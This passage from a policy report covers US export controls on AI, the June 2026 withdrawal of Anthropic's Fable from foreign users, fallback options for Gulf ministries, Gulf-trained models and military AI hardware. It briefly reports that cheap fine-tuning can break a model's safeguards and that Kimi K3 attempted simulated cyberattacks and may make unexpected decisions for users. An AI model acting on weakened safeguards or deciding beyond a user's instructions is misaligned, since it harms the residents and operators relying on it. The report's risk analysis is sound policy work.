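| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services; other companies' clouds follow soon after | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

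Fable's users were therefore without it for between 18 and 19 days. Little is publicly known about what customers abroad did in that time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that work stopped mid-task at businesses that had built the models into their operations. One customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. Most other customers probably went back to an older model, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Fable had been out for only three days. A letter covering a model that ministries had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

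Fable also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic had trained it to block the technique Amazon had found. It succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the older Opus 4.8. Within days some users complained that Fable's performance had worsened, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

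### What legal authority remains

Under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, classification 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The November 2026 rule formally removed the classification, according to Morrison Foerster.

This does not prevent another order like the one in June, because the Commerce Department did not use that classification. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other grounds in the letter:

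- **The Export Control Reform Act of 2018.** It lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS cannot repeal an act of Congress.
- **Section 744.22 of the EAR.** It lets BIS inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because of the risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia. This section is not among the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule.

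A letter of this kind takes effect immediately, without a public draft or comment period. It is much less clear that such a letter can lawfully cover the use of a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights.

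The government could reply that someone with enough of the model's answers can train an imitation of it. But a skilled programmer can also work out a program's source code from its compiled version, and the EAR do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds that the weights fit export control law best. However, a control limited to the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

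Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. BIS's November rule on remote access still does not treat renting out chips as an export.

These doubts give a foreign ministry little protection, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a lawsuit can take months. The UAE's promotion to Group A:5 in July would not have helped either, because the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, including close allies. If G42 became an American company, its Emirati employees and customers would still be foreign nationals.

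Customers also cannot easily predict the next order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August 2026 but declined to publish it.

### Online services, licensed weights and open weights

What an operator keeps after a withdrawal depends mainly on who holds the weights.

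| | Foreign company's online service | Licensed weights on local servers | Open weights on local servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If permission ends | Stops, possibly within hours | Runs until the licence or its software key expires | Keeps running |
| New versions | Stop | Stop | Continue if the developer still publishes them |
| Security fixes | Stop with the service | Stop, unless the EAR allow them | The operator or outside programmers write them |
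| Support | Ends | Ends, or needs a licence | The operator's own staff or a local contractor |

An online service is the easiest option to run for as long as the operator has access to it. Anthropic developed the new safeguard for Fable and installed it for everyone within three weeks. An operator with its own copy of a model would have to notice such a problem, train a safeguard and install it without the developer's help.

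Some developers license closed weights for use in a customer's own data centre. Google offers this for its Gemini models, and the French company Mistral offers it for some of its own. If the United States withdrew permission, weights that had arrived lawfully could probably stay in use, because running them on the same servers involves no new export. But many such products need a software key from the supplier. With a key that lasts 90 days, a ministry would have at most three months to replace the model. It should therefore ask for a key that doesn't expire, or at least one that lasts longer than switching models would take.

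Moving the weights would still be a problem. The June letter covered transfers within a country as well as exports, so under similar terms a ministry might need a licence to pass its copy to another Emirati agency.

Nobody can switch off open weights that an operator has already downloaded. They generally fall outside the EAR, and even the Diffusion Rule exempted them, as King & Spalding points out. But running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Five GB300s, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could barely hold the weights and would have almost no room left for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

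Sixty-four chips would cost about $2.6 million at the H100 price of $40,000 each, and more if they were GB300s. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the number of chips in G42's 2025 authorisation. A small country without a large data centre would probably have to rent the hardware, and the owner could then cut off its access.

### Models trained in the Gulf

Gulf governments have also paid for their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B from scratch in 2023. The institute used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s in Amazon's cloud, so it depended on an American company during training, but it could run the finished model anywhere.

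Jais 2 comes from G42, Abu Dhabi's AI university MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras. They also trained it from scratch, on Cerebras machines. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Jais 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on a little over 2 trillion tokens took an estimated total of about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for closed models. The rule would also have covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, but it would not have applied to Jais 2, both because the model was below the threshold and because its weights are open.

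Other Gulf models began with foreign weights. MBZUAI and G42 built the first K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Its successor, K2 Think V2, uses a 70-billion-parameter model that MBZUAI trained itself. The Saudi data and AI authority made most of its first ALLaM models by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic text, using Nvidia chips. Humain now runs its chatbot on a later ALLaM model with 34 billion parameters.

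Alibaba and Meta cannot take back weights they have already published, so these models are as safe from withdrawal as Falcon or Jais. Developers who build on them still depend on the two companies for the next generation. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, a developer that had always started from Qwen would need another base model or enough chips to train its own.

None of these models is close to the leaders in general ability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the top 50 models all came from the United States or China. Developers' own scores can look better. K2 Think's developers reported about 91 per cent on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that the training data overlapped with some of the tests and that the comparison disadvantaged rival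 models.

The gap is smaller in Arabic. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute reported that its 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 Arabic had beaten Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on a public Arabic leaderboard. Both rivals were more than a year old by then, so the result does not show that Falcon would beat a current model such as Kimi K3. Still, it suggests that a fairly small Gulf model, which needs far fewer chips than Kimi K3, can answer Arabic questions well enough for a public service.

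### The case for sovereignty by necessity

In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski argued that the June withdrawal showed the US government can withdraw advanced models within days, even from allies. They said these models are becoming important for defending computer networks, and that hardly any other country can train one that keeps up with the leaders. They therefore recommended that governments secure what they can afford: local servers, open-weight models, trained staff and a diplomatic agreement on continued access. They estimated that local servers for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

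Pessimism about training stems from its cost, which has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But a country willing to lag behind benefits from better methods, which halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer can therefore match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing originally needed.

Abu Dhabi has fewer financial limits than most of the countries Woodward and Rogoyski have in mind. G42's authorised GB300s could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the estimate for Jais 2, in about a month, assuming that each chip reaches 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed of roughly 2,500 trillion operations per second. A training run of that size would still need excellent data and researchers who had worked on similar runs. Woodward and Rogoyski are probably right that money alone cannot buy this experience, and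 the Gulf models so far are evidence for this.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the June order should not be seen as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. The evidence supports him on intent, since Americans lost access to the models too. But a ministry has to plan for an outage whatever its cause. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect governments to reuse a tool once they have tried it. Mayer Brown reports some support for this: on 26 June another developer limited a new release to trusted partners at the US government's request.

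Their case for open weights is strongest for ordinary public services and weakest for cyber defence, the subject they care about most. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models in July:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run code of its choice | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
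| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

A security team that lost its closed model could therefore miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker would find. The practical loss may be smaller than it appears from the table, because the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Fable also passes many cybersecurity requests to an older model. A resident asking TAMM about a trade licence would probably notice no difference.

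Another recommendation fits the Gulf badly. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight fallback. A UAE ministry that signed a contract with a Chinese online service could endanger the trust on which its chip deliveries depend. Running downloaded Chinese weights on local servers is less risky because the developer cannot access the data. In July, 179 American technology founders and companies asked Washington, through a letter, to recognise this distinction.

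Washington may restrict Chinese open-weight models, and the letter was a response to reports that it was considering this. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns with policymakers about the Chinese models. China's draft export controls could also reduce future releases of these models. A Gulf government can protect itself cheaply by storing several models now, including American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron.

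Open weights give the operator more time, because installed chips usually last for years, while an online service can become unavailable in 90 minutes. The operator still depends on American chips, because open weights need accelerators to run.

### What a tested fallback requires

To keep a model running, the operator needs a stored copy of the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a working version of the serving software and a copy of the licence. It should keep all of these at two sites and check that the model starts without an internet connection.

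The chatbot may also depend on a second, easily overlooked model. Many chatbots search thousands of official documents for the right passage using an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers. Different embedding models produce incompatible numbers, so if a foreign service supplied this model too, the engineers must convert all the documents again with a local one before the service disappears.

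Evaluation in Arabic should use real questions from residents, with personal details removed. The test set should include formal Arabic, Gulf dialects, Arabic typed in Latin letters and sentences that switch to English halfway through. Native speakers should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and officials should check the fees and deadlines in the answers against current rules.

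Small tests can mislead because chance may account for a gap of up to 4 points between two models that each answer about 85 per cent of 500 questions correctly. With 2,000 questions, that falls to about 2 points. Engineers should also count tokens, because a model that splits Arabic text into 50 per cent more tokens needs roughly 50 per cent more computing for the same answer.

Safety testing matters more for a fallback model than it did for the online service, because a ministry loses the provider's classifiers and monitoring along with its model. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the July tests, and adapting a model can weaken its safeguards further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to compromise a model's safeguards. The experiment also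 found that harmless training data can weaken them, so a ministry that trains its fallback model on local documents should repeat the safety tests afterwards, in Arabic as well as English.

Agents need stricter limits than chatbots. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear. A service like TAMM AutoGov, which renews licences without waiting for a request, should give a fallback model access only to the records it needs and ask the resident to confirm any payment.

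The operator then has to rehearse the switch with real users. June's order suggests that the staff on duty on a Friday night should be able to move the whole service within 90 minutes, without the old provider's help. They also need enough chips to run the replacement. If the old model ran in Microsoft's data centre, the ministry cannot assume that it may use the same accelerators for the new one.

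When the original model returns, the engineers should test it again before moving residents back to it. A ministry that used Fable for programming, for example, would have found in July that the model refused some requests it had accepted in June.

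## How the restrictions changed what Gulf AI systems are for

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have pursued five main aims with their AI systems: training leading models, selling computing to other countries, running public services, earning income outside oil and strengthening their defences. Governments normally hedge to protect aims they already have, but three years of licences, quotas and delays may have changed these aims somewhat.

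Between 2023 and 2026, both countries put less emphasis on competing with the best American models and more on running models for other people. American export controls encouraged this shift because American data-centre operators got chips before Gulf companies did, but a lack of experienced researchers probably mattered more.

### What the two governments said they wanted

The UAE wanted to lead in AI long before it needed licences for chips. It appointed an AI minister in 2017, and in 2019 its cabinet approved a national strategy running to 2031, according to Fortune (2023). Its best-known result in 2023 was the model Falcon 180B, released about six weeks before BIS announced it was extending the chip controls to the Gulf.

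A year later, ministers were talking more about data centres. "We are focusing on becoming a hub for data centres," the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in Gulf News' *Gitex 2024* (2024), pointing to the country's spare electricity. After the May 2025 agreement with Washington, officials began to state their goals in tokens. Al Olama spoke of a "token factory" producing 60 trillion tokens, according to The National (2025). By February 2026, G42 planned a centre that could produce up to 100 trillion a day (Essaid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build ‘agent factory’ to manage self-running AI systems*).

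That would be 9 million tokens a day for each of the UAE's about 11 million residents, so most of the output must be for export. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that Abu Dhabi could serve nearly four billion people with little delay, from Singapore to Milan (Reddy (2026), in *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). The aim is partly diplomatic. Al Olama told The National (2026) that the UAE was not seeking a profit and wanted to offer other countries "sovereign options" on which they could build their own models.

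Public services also became a larger aim. In April 2026, the UAE government announced that half of its sectors, services and operations would use AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office. The Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with agents (MBZUAI, 2026). Because the deadline is 2028, these figures show the government's plans and not yet its results.

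Saudi Arabia started with a narrower plan. In autumn 2025, AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* described the Saudi strategy as more modest than the Emirati one and focused on domestic uses. According to CSET, Saudi officials said Humain's first 18,000 GB300s would train national models for government, industry and universities.

By February 2026, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wanted Saudi Arabia to become the world's largest exporter of tokens (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world’s largest AI token exporter*, 2026). Humain then agreed to reserve at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian developer Cohere's next models (Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*). In its October plan with Nvidia, 50 of the 84 megawatts were for an American customer. Saudi Arabia may therefore host a good deal of training for foreign companies'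 models.

| Aim | UAE, before and after | Saudi Arabia, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training leading models | Falcon 180B in 2023; the K2 Horizon family in 2026 | ALLaM and chips for national models; then mainly other developers' open-weight models |
| Selling computing abroad | A data-centre hub; then up to 100 trillion tokens a day | Mainly domestic uses; then the largest token exporter |
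| Public services | Part of the 2019 strategy; then AI agents in half of government | A planned use of national models; some services reportedly on new chips |
| Income outside oil | Unchanged as an aim | Unchanged as an aim, but Humain now needs outside money |

### Exporting tokens instead of oil

The Gulf states' aim of earning income outside oil has changed least. Powers (2026) notes in *Nvidia in the Gulf* that their national plans resemble one another partly because the same few consultancies advised them all. One of these firms, PwC, predicts that AI will add at least $135 billion to the Saudi economy in 2030, or 12.4 per cent of GDP, and $96 billion to the Emirati economy. Consultancies that sell advice on AI have a commercial interest in forecasting large gains from it.

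Gulf officials present tokens as a new way to export energy. "AI is an energy game," Amin said, according to Zawya. But in Zeoli's figures, electricity made up only an eighth of the cash cost of running an A100, before counting the price of the chip. Cheap power is therefore a modest advantage. A Gulf exporter also still needs American chips, which the US government can withhold, while an oil well depends less on yearly deliveries of new equipment.

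The Saudi plan still depends on oil money. Amin wants outsiders to provide 70 per cent of Humain's financing. But according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026), the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain on 1 November 2026, paying about $2.6 billion in cash during the year. The sovereign wealth fund kept the other 51 per cent.

### Did attention move from training to applications?

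Just Security argues that most new Gulf deals apply existing technology instead of pursuing the most advanced models. Its examples include Aramco's work with IBM on industrial AI and G42's banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. Gulf executives have said much the same. In January 2026, Xiao predicted that only a handful of large companies would keep investing heavily in training, and said that demand for inference already far exceeded supply.

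*Jais 3* (2026), the latest version of Abu Dhabi's Arabic model, also fits this description. Its developers had trained Jais 2 from scratch, but they built Jais 3 by training the finished K2 Horizon models further on Arabic. They designed it to complete tasks such as editing spreadsheets and searching the web, as well as to answer questions.

But the K2 Horizon models are evidence against the claim, because MBZUAI trained all six from scratch. The largest has 375 billion parameters. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), it came first or second on most agent and programming tests against four other open-weight models from about the same time, but was weaker in expert-level science.

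The amount of computing helps settle the question. The table uses the common estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | September 2026 | 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 |
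| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |

The UAE's largest training run in 2026 was about the same size as its largest in 2023. If the cost of training a leading model kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it rose roughly fortyfold over those three years. Better methods let MBZUAI get a much stronger model from the same amount of computing, but the UAE did not try to match the leaders' growth.

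The budgets also favour running models over training them. Pre-training all six K2 Horizon models took about 8.4 × 10^24 operations. On H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that would take 5.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2.35 an hour. The full cost was certainly higher, since this estimate leaves out salaries, experiments, later training and the computing that produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Stargate UAE, which will mainly run models for customers, is to cost more than $30 billion.

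The claim therefore holds for frontier models but not for training in general. The UAE still trains good models of its own, but spends most of its money on serving models. Saudi Arabia has moved further away from training. Humain, whose own ALLaM model has 34 billion parameters, announced in November 2026 that it would make a 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model available in the kingdom in December (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*).

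### Researchers, money, demand and war

Chip controls were probably not the main reason for this change. Gulf developers were somewhat short of computing for larger runs in 2024 and 2025, when G42 was waiting for its first large delivery, but the controls did not stop them from renting chips abroad, as the Technology Innovation Institute had done for Falcon 180B. Once G42 has all 35,000 of its authorised GB300s, those chips could repeat the pre-training of all six K2 Horizon models in about three days.

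Money is not a good explanation for Abu Dhabi either, since a training run of 10^26 operations, more than 20 times its largest so far, would cost about $165 million at the same rent. Money matters more in Riyadh. An adviser told Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*, that the sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to draw less on state money. Amin told Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, that the industry pays $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, so the 3 gigawatts he plans for Humain would cost $33 billion to $36 billion. An investor who lends that much wants paying tenants, which favours renting out capacity over training a national model.

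The shortage of researchers is harder to solve. Amin named it and computing as the two big obstacles to building a leading model. ALLaM used about 4,000 GPUs, and Humain's 2025 authorisation covers almost nine times as many chips, so a shortage of computing alone cannot explain his reluctance. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than 50 per cent in Saudi Arabia and Singapore. The institute behind K2 Horizon has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, where it can hire people who would not move to the Gulf.

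The evidence on demand is mixed. Just Security reports signs that the region's demand for advanced chips has fallen, while Amin says customers buy all his capacity before he installs it. Both may be right if foreign tenants are buying more than Saudi companies. Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom, which suggests customers need some incentive.

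The change began before the war started in February 2026. Saudi officials were already emphasising applications, and Al Olama had said in December 2025 that the UAE would expand with demand instead of building "blindly". The war has mainly threatened the newer aim of selling computing, because tenants worry about drones and insurance. That export business has also had setbacks elsewhere. DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) reports that a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya fell through in May. Four months earlier, Xiao had said his company's projects there were making progress.

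The controls did have two clearer effects. First, if the Emirati government wanted large data centres quickly, it had good reason to host American companies, which mostly serve their own customers. The draft agreement of May 2025 reserved most of the chips for American companies, and Washington also granted their licences first.

The second effect followed the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. When Martin asked about the withdrawal, Amin said that building a leading model would take time and that open-weight models were his short-term strategy "to guarantee sovereignty". Humain now wants a range of models that nobody can switch off, even if others trained them.

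### Qatar and Kuwait

Qatar has followed a similar course to its larger neighbours, but later. Its national AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion partnership with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure, according to Blake. Qatar also trains an Arabic model, Fanar, and its sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The country still needs a licence for each delivery of advanced chips, and much of the $20 billion plan therefore depends on decisions in Washington.

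Kuwait has mostly bought shares in AI infrastructure abroad. Just Security reports that Kuwaiti AI ventures have struggled at home. Investing abroad can earn Kuwait non-oil income without an export licence, but it gives Kuwaiti ministries no computing of their own.

### What is known about military AI

Gulf governments publish much less about military AI than about chatbots. The best-documented military work is on drones. EDGE, a state-owned Emirati arms group, makes drones and guided weapons. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with the American company Anduril to build autonomous aircraft in the UAE. Powers writes that the UAE kept working with China on drones and other military technology after G42 cut its Chinese ties.

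No Gulf state has published how many accelerators its armed forces use. The tasks allow a rough estimate, because the part of a system in the field needs very different hardware from the part at headquarters.

A drone that recognises vehicles has to do so on board, since an enemy can jam its radio link. A small recognition network needs around 30 billion operations per image, or 0.9 trillion operations a second at 30 images a second. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots and drones that draws up to 60 watts, can perform about 138 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. The network would use less than 1 per cent of the module's peak computing speed.

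The Orin's TPP is about 138 × 8 = 1,100, less than a quarter of the main limit in 3A090, so the accelerator controls hardly affect this part of military AI.

Headquarters staff might use a language model to translate and summarise reports. Four H100s can serve Jais 2 with 8-bit weights to 55 users at once, so 1,000 simultaneous users would need about 73 H100s. Training the recognition networks and running simulations takes more computing power, but usually far less than training a large language model. A defence ministry could do a great deal with 1 per cent of the chips that the Commerce Department authorised for G42.

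| Military task | Where it runs | Likely hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in a drone's video | On the drone | One small module |
| Navigating when satellite signals fail | On the drone | The same module |
| Translating and summarising reports | The ministry's own servers | Dozens of accelerators for 1,000 simultaneous users |
| Training recognition networks, running simulations | A data centre | Varies widely; usually much less than a large language model |

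### What the July 2026 rule changed for the armed forces

Before July 2026, the EAR also required exporters to get a licence for any item they knew was for a rocket or drone in the UAE with a range of at least 300 kilometres, even an ordinary chip they could otherwise have shipped freely. The same applied if nobody could determine the drone's range and payload. Americans needed permission to help with such projects.

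These restrictions applied because the UAE was in Group D:4, and they ended when BIS removed it from the group. BIS also approved the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces by name for both accelerators and the full STA exception. According to the Federal Register notice, the change will "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests".

| Export or activity | Before July 2026 | Now |
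|---|---|---|
| Accelerators for the Ministry of Defence | Licence | No licence |
| Accelerators for a state-owned arms company or a contractor | Licence | Licence |
| Ordinary parts for a drone with a range of 300 km or more | Licence | No licence on these grounds |
| An American engineer's work on such a drone | Licence | No licence on these grounds |
| Goods on the missile-technology list | Licence, with few exceptions | Licence, with more exceptions |

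The last row covers parts that the United States controls because of their use in missiles. Exporters can now use the exception for temporary exports to show a controlled drone at an Emirati defence fair, for example, which the old rules did not allow. A separate restriction on drones and missiles meant to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons still applies, as do the State Department's rules, which cover most complete weapons.

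The ministry's approval does not cover EDGE, a state-owned corporation. If EDGE's engineers trained drone software on a cluster the ministry bought, the purchase might need a licence after all.

Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, so the 300-kilometre rule applies there. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the UAE's new status.

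There is little sign that chip controls changed what Gulf armed forces want from AI. If anything, the influence ran the other way, because the UAE's support in the war with Iran helped it get better terms for chips.

### Alignment, China or several partners

Analysts disagree about where the controls are leading the Gulf. Some think the controls bind it to the United States. The Middle East Institute argued in January 2026 that a clear route to American chips would keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grows. Powers agrees that the ties are strong but describes Gulf spending on American AI as a kind of "protection money" with which the ruling families hope to buy military support.

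This view predicts that Gulf companies would give up Chinese suppliers and stay loyal even when American deliveries were late. They did so with chips. G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware less than two months after the October 2023 rule, and later waited about a year for the first chips under the 2025 agreement without turning to Huawei. But Xiao gave the press another reason for the break, saying that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain". Some of the shift credited to the controls may therefore have happened because American products were better.

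The opposite view is that restrictions drive customers to China. Armed drones are a good precedent, because the United States refused to sell them to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the 2010s and both bought Chinese ones. In AI, no Gulf government is known to have bought a large Huawei cluster, or to have moved important services to a Chinese cloud while American chips were unavailable, which would be the strongest evidence for this view. Huawei had few chips to sell, and a buyer would have risked losing its deliveries of American chips.

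Gulf companies can use Chinese models without buying Chinese hardware or sending data to China. The first K2 Think used Alibaba's Qwen, and Humain has built an AI platform on M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Martin. Powers writes that when G42 gave up its stake in ByteDance, the shares went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company. The Emirati state kept an interest in Chinese technology while its main AI company became acceptable to Washington.

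A third group of analysts expects the Gulf to keep options in several countries. Amin describes Humain as a "Switzerland" for open models. Humain has partnerships with Mistral and the American company Reflection AI and a platform based on a Chinese model, and it plans offices in the United States, France and the United Kingdom.

Europe is the newest of these options. In February 2025, about three weeks after the Diffusion Rule was published, the UAE agreed to invest 30 to 50 billion euros in an AI campus in France. This investment, MGX's commitment to Mistral's Paris data centre and Aramco's stake in Pasqal all give Gulf states an interest in ventures that neither the US nor China controls.

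Despite their size, these investments provide limited independence. The Paris data centre will use Nvidia chips, so American rules still cover its hardware. The UAE has also pledged $1.4 trillion to the United States, about 25 times the upper end of its pledge to France. Gulf governments would need contracts that reserve computing in Europe for their own use, and preferably a tested way of moving services there, for Europe to be a real alternative.

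| View | What would support it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Controls bind the Gulf to the United States | Gulf buyers stay with American chips despite delays | They did, in both countries |
| Controls push the Gulf towards China | Large purchases of Chinese chips or cloud services | No known large purchase of AI chips; Chinese open-weight models in use; UAE military ties continue |
| Gulf states keep several options | Working systems that survive the loss of one partner | Several sources of models and some European investments, but almost all on American chips |

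So far, the first view explains the Gulf's choice of chips, and the third explains its choice of models and some of its investments. The second has the least support but could still be right. The Gulf has always had a realistic prospect of getting more American chips, so nobody has seen what its governments would do without that prospect.

The UAE has more to lose, because its approved entities already have terms that Saudi Arabia lacks. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst quoted by Hancock, thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. If Saudi Arabia got one, Humain might become more cautious about Chinese models.

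### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has separate American and Chinese systems and has been more open than any Gulf state about keeping both options. When it began considering Huawei's chips, American accelerators could still enter the country without a licence, so it had no special approval to protect. G42, by contrast, has had to think about its next licence since 2023.

Chip restrictions may not be the main reason Humain chose MiniMax. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme based a new version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore needed no licence for American accelerators at the time, so chip restrictions cannot have been the reason for that choice. Developers in both Saudi Arabia and Singapore could download a capable model for free and adapt it to their own languages.

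Both countries have needed licences since November 2026. If Malaysia drops its Chinese system to secure American chips, that would support the view that controls bind countries to the United States. If it expands the Chinese system because licences take too long, that would be the first clear example in AI chips of the opposite view.
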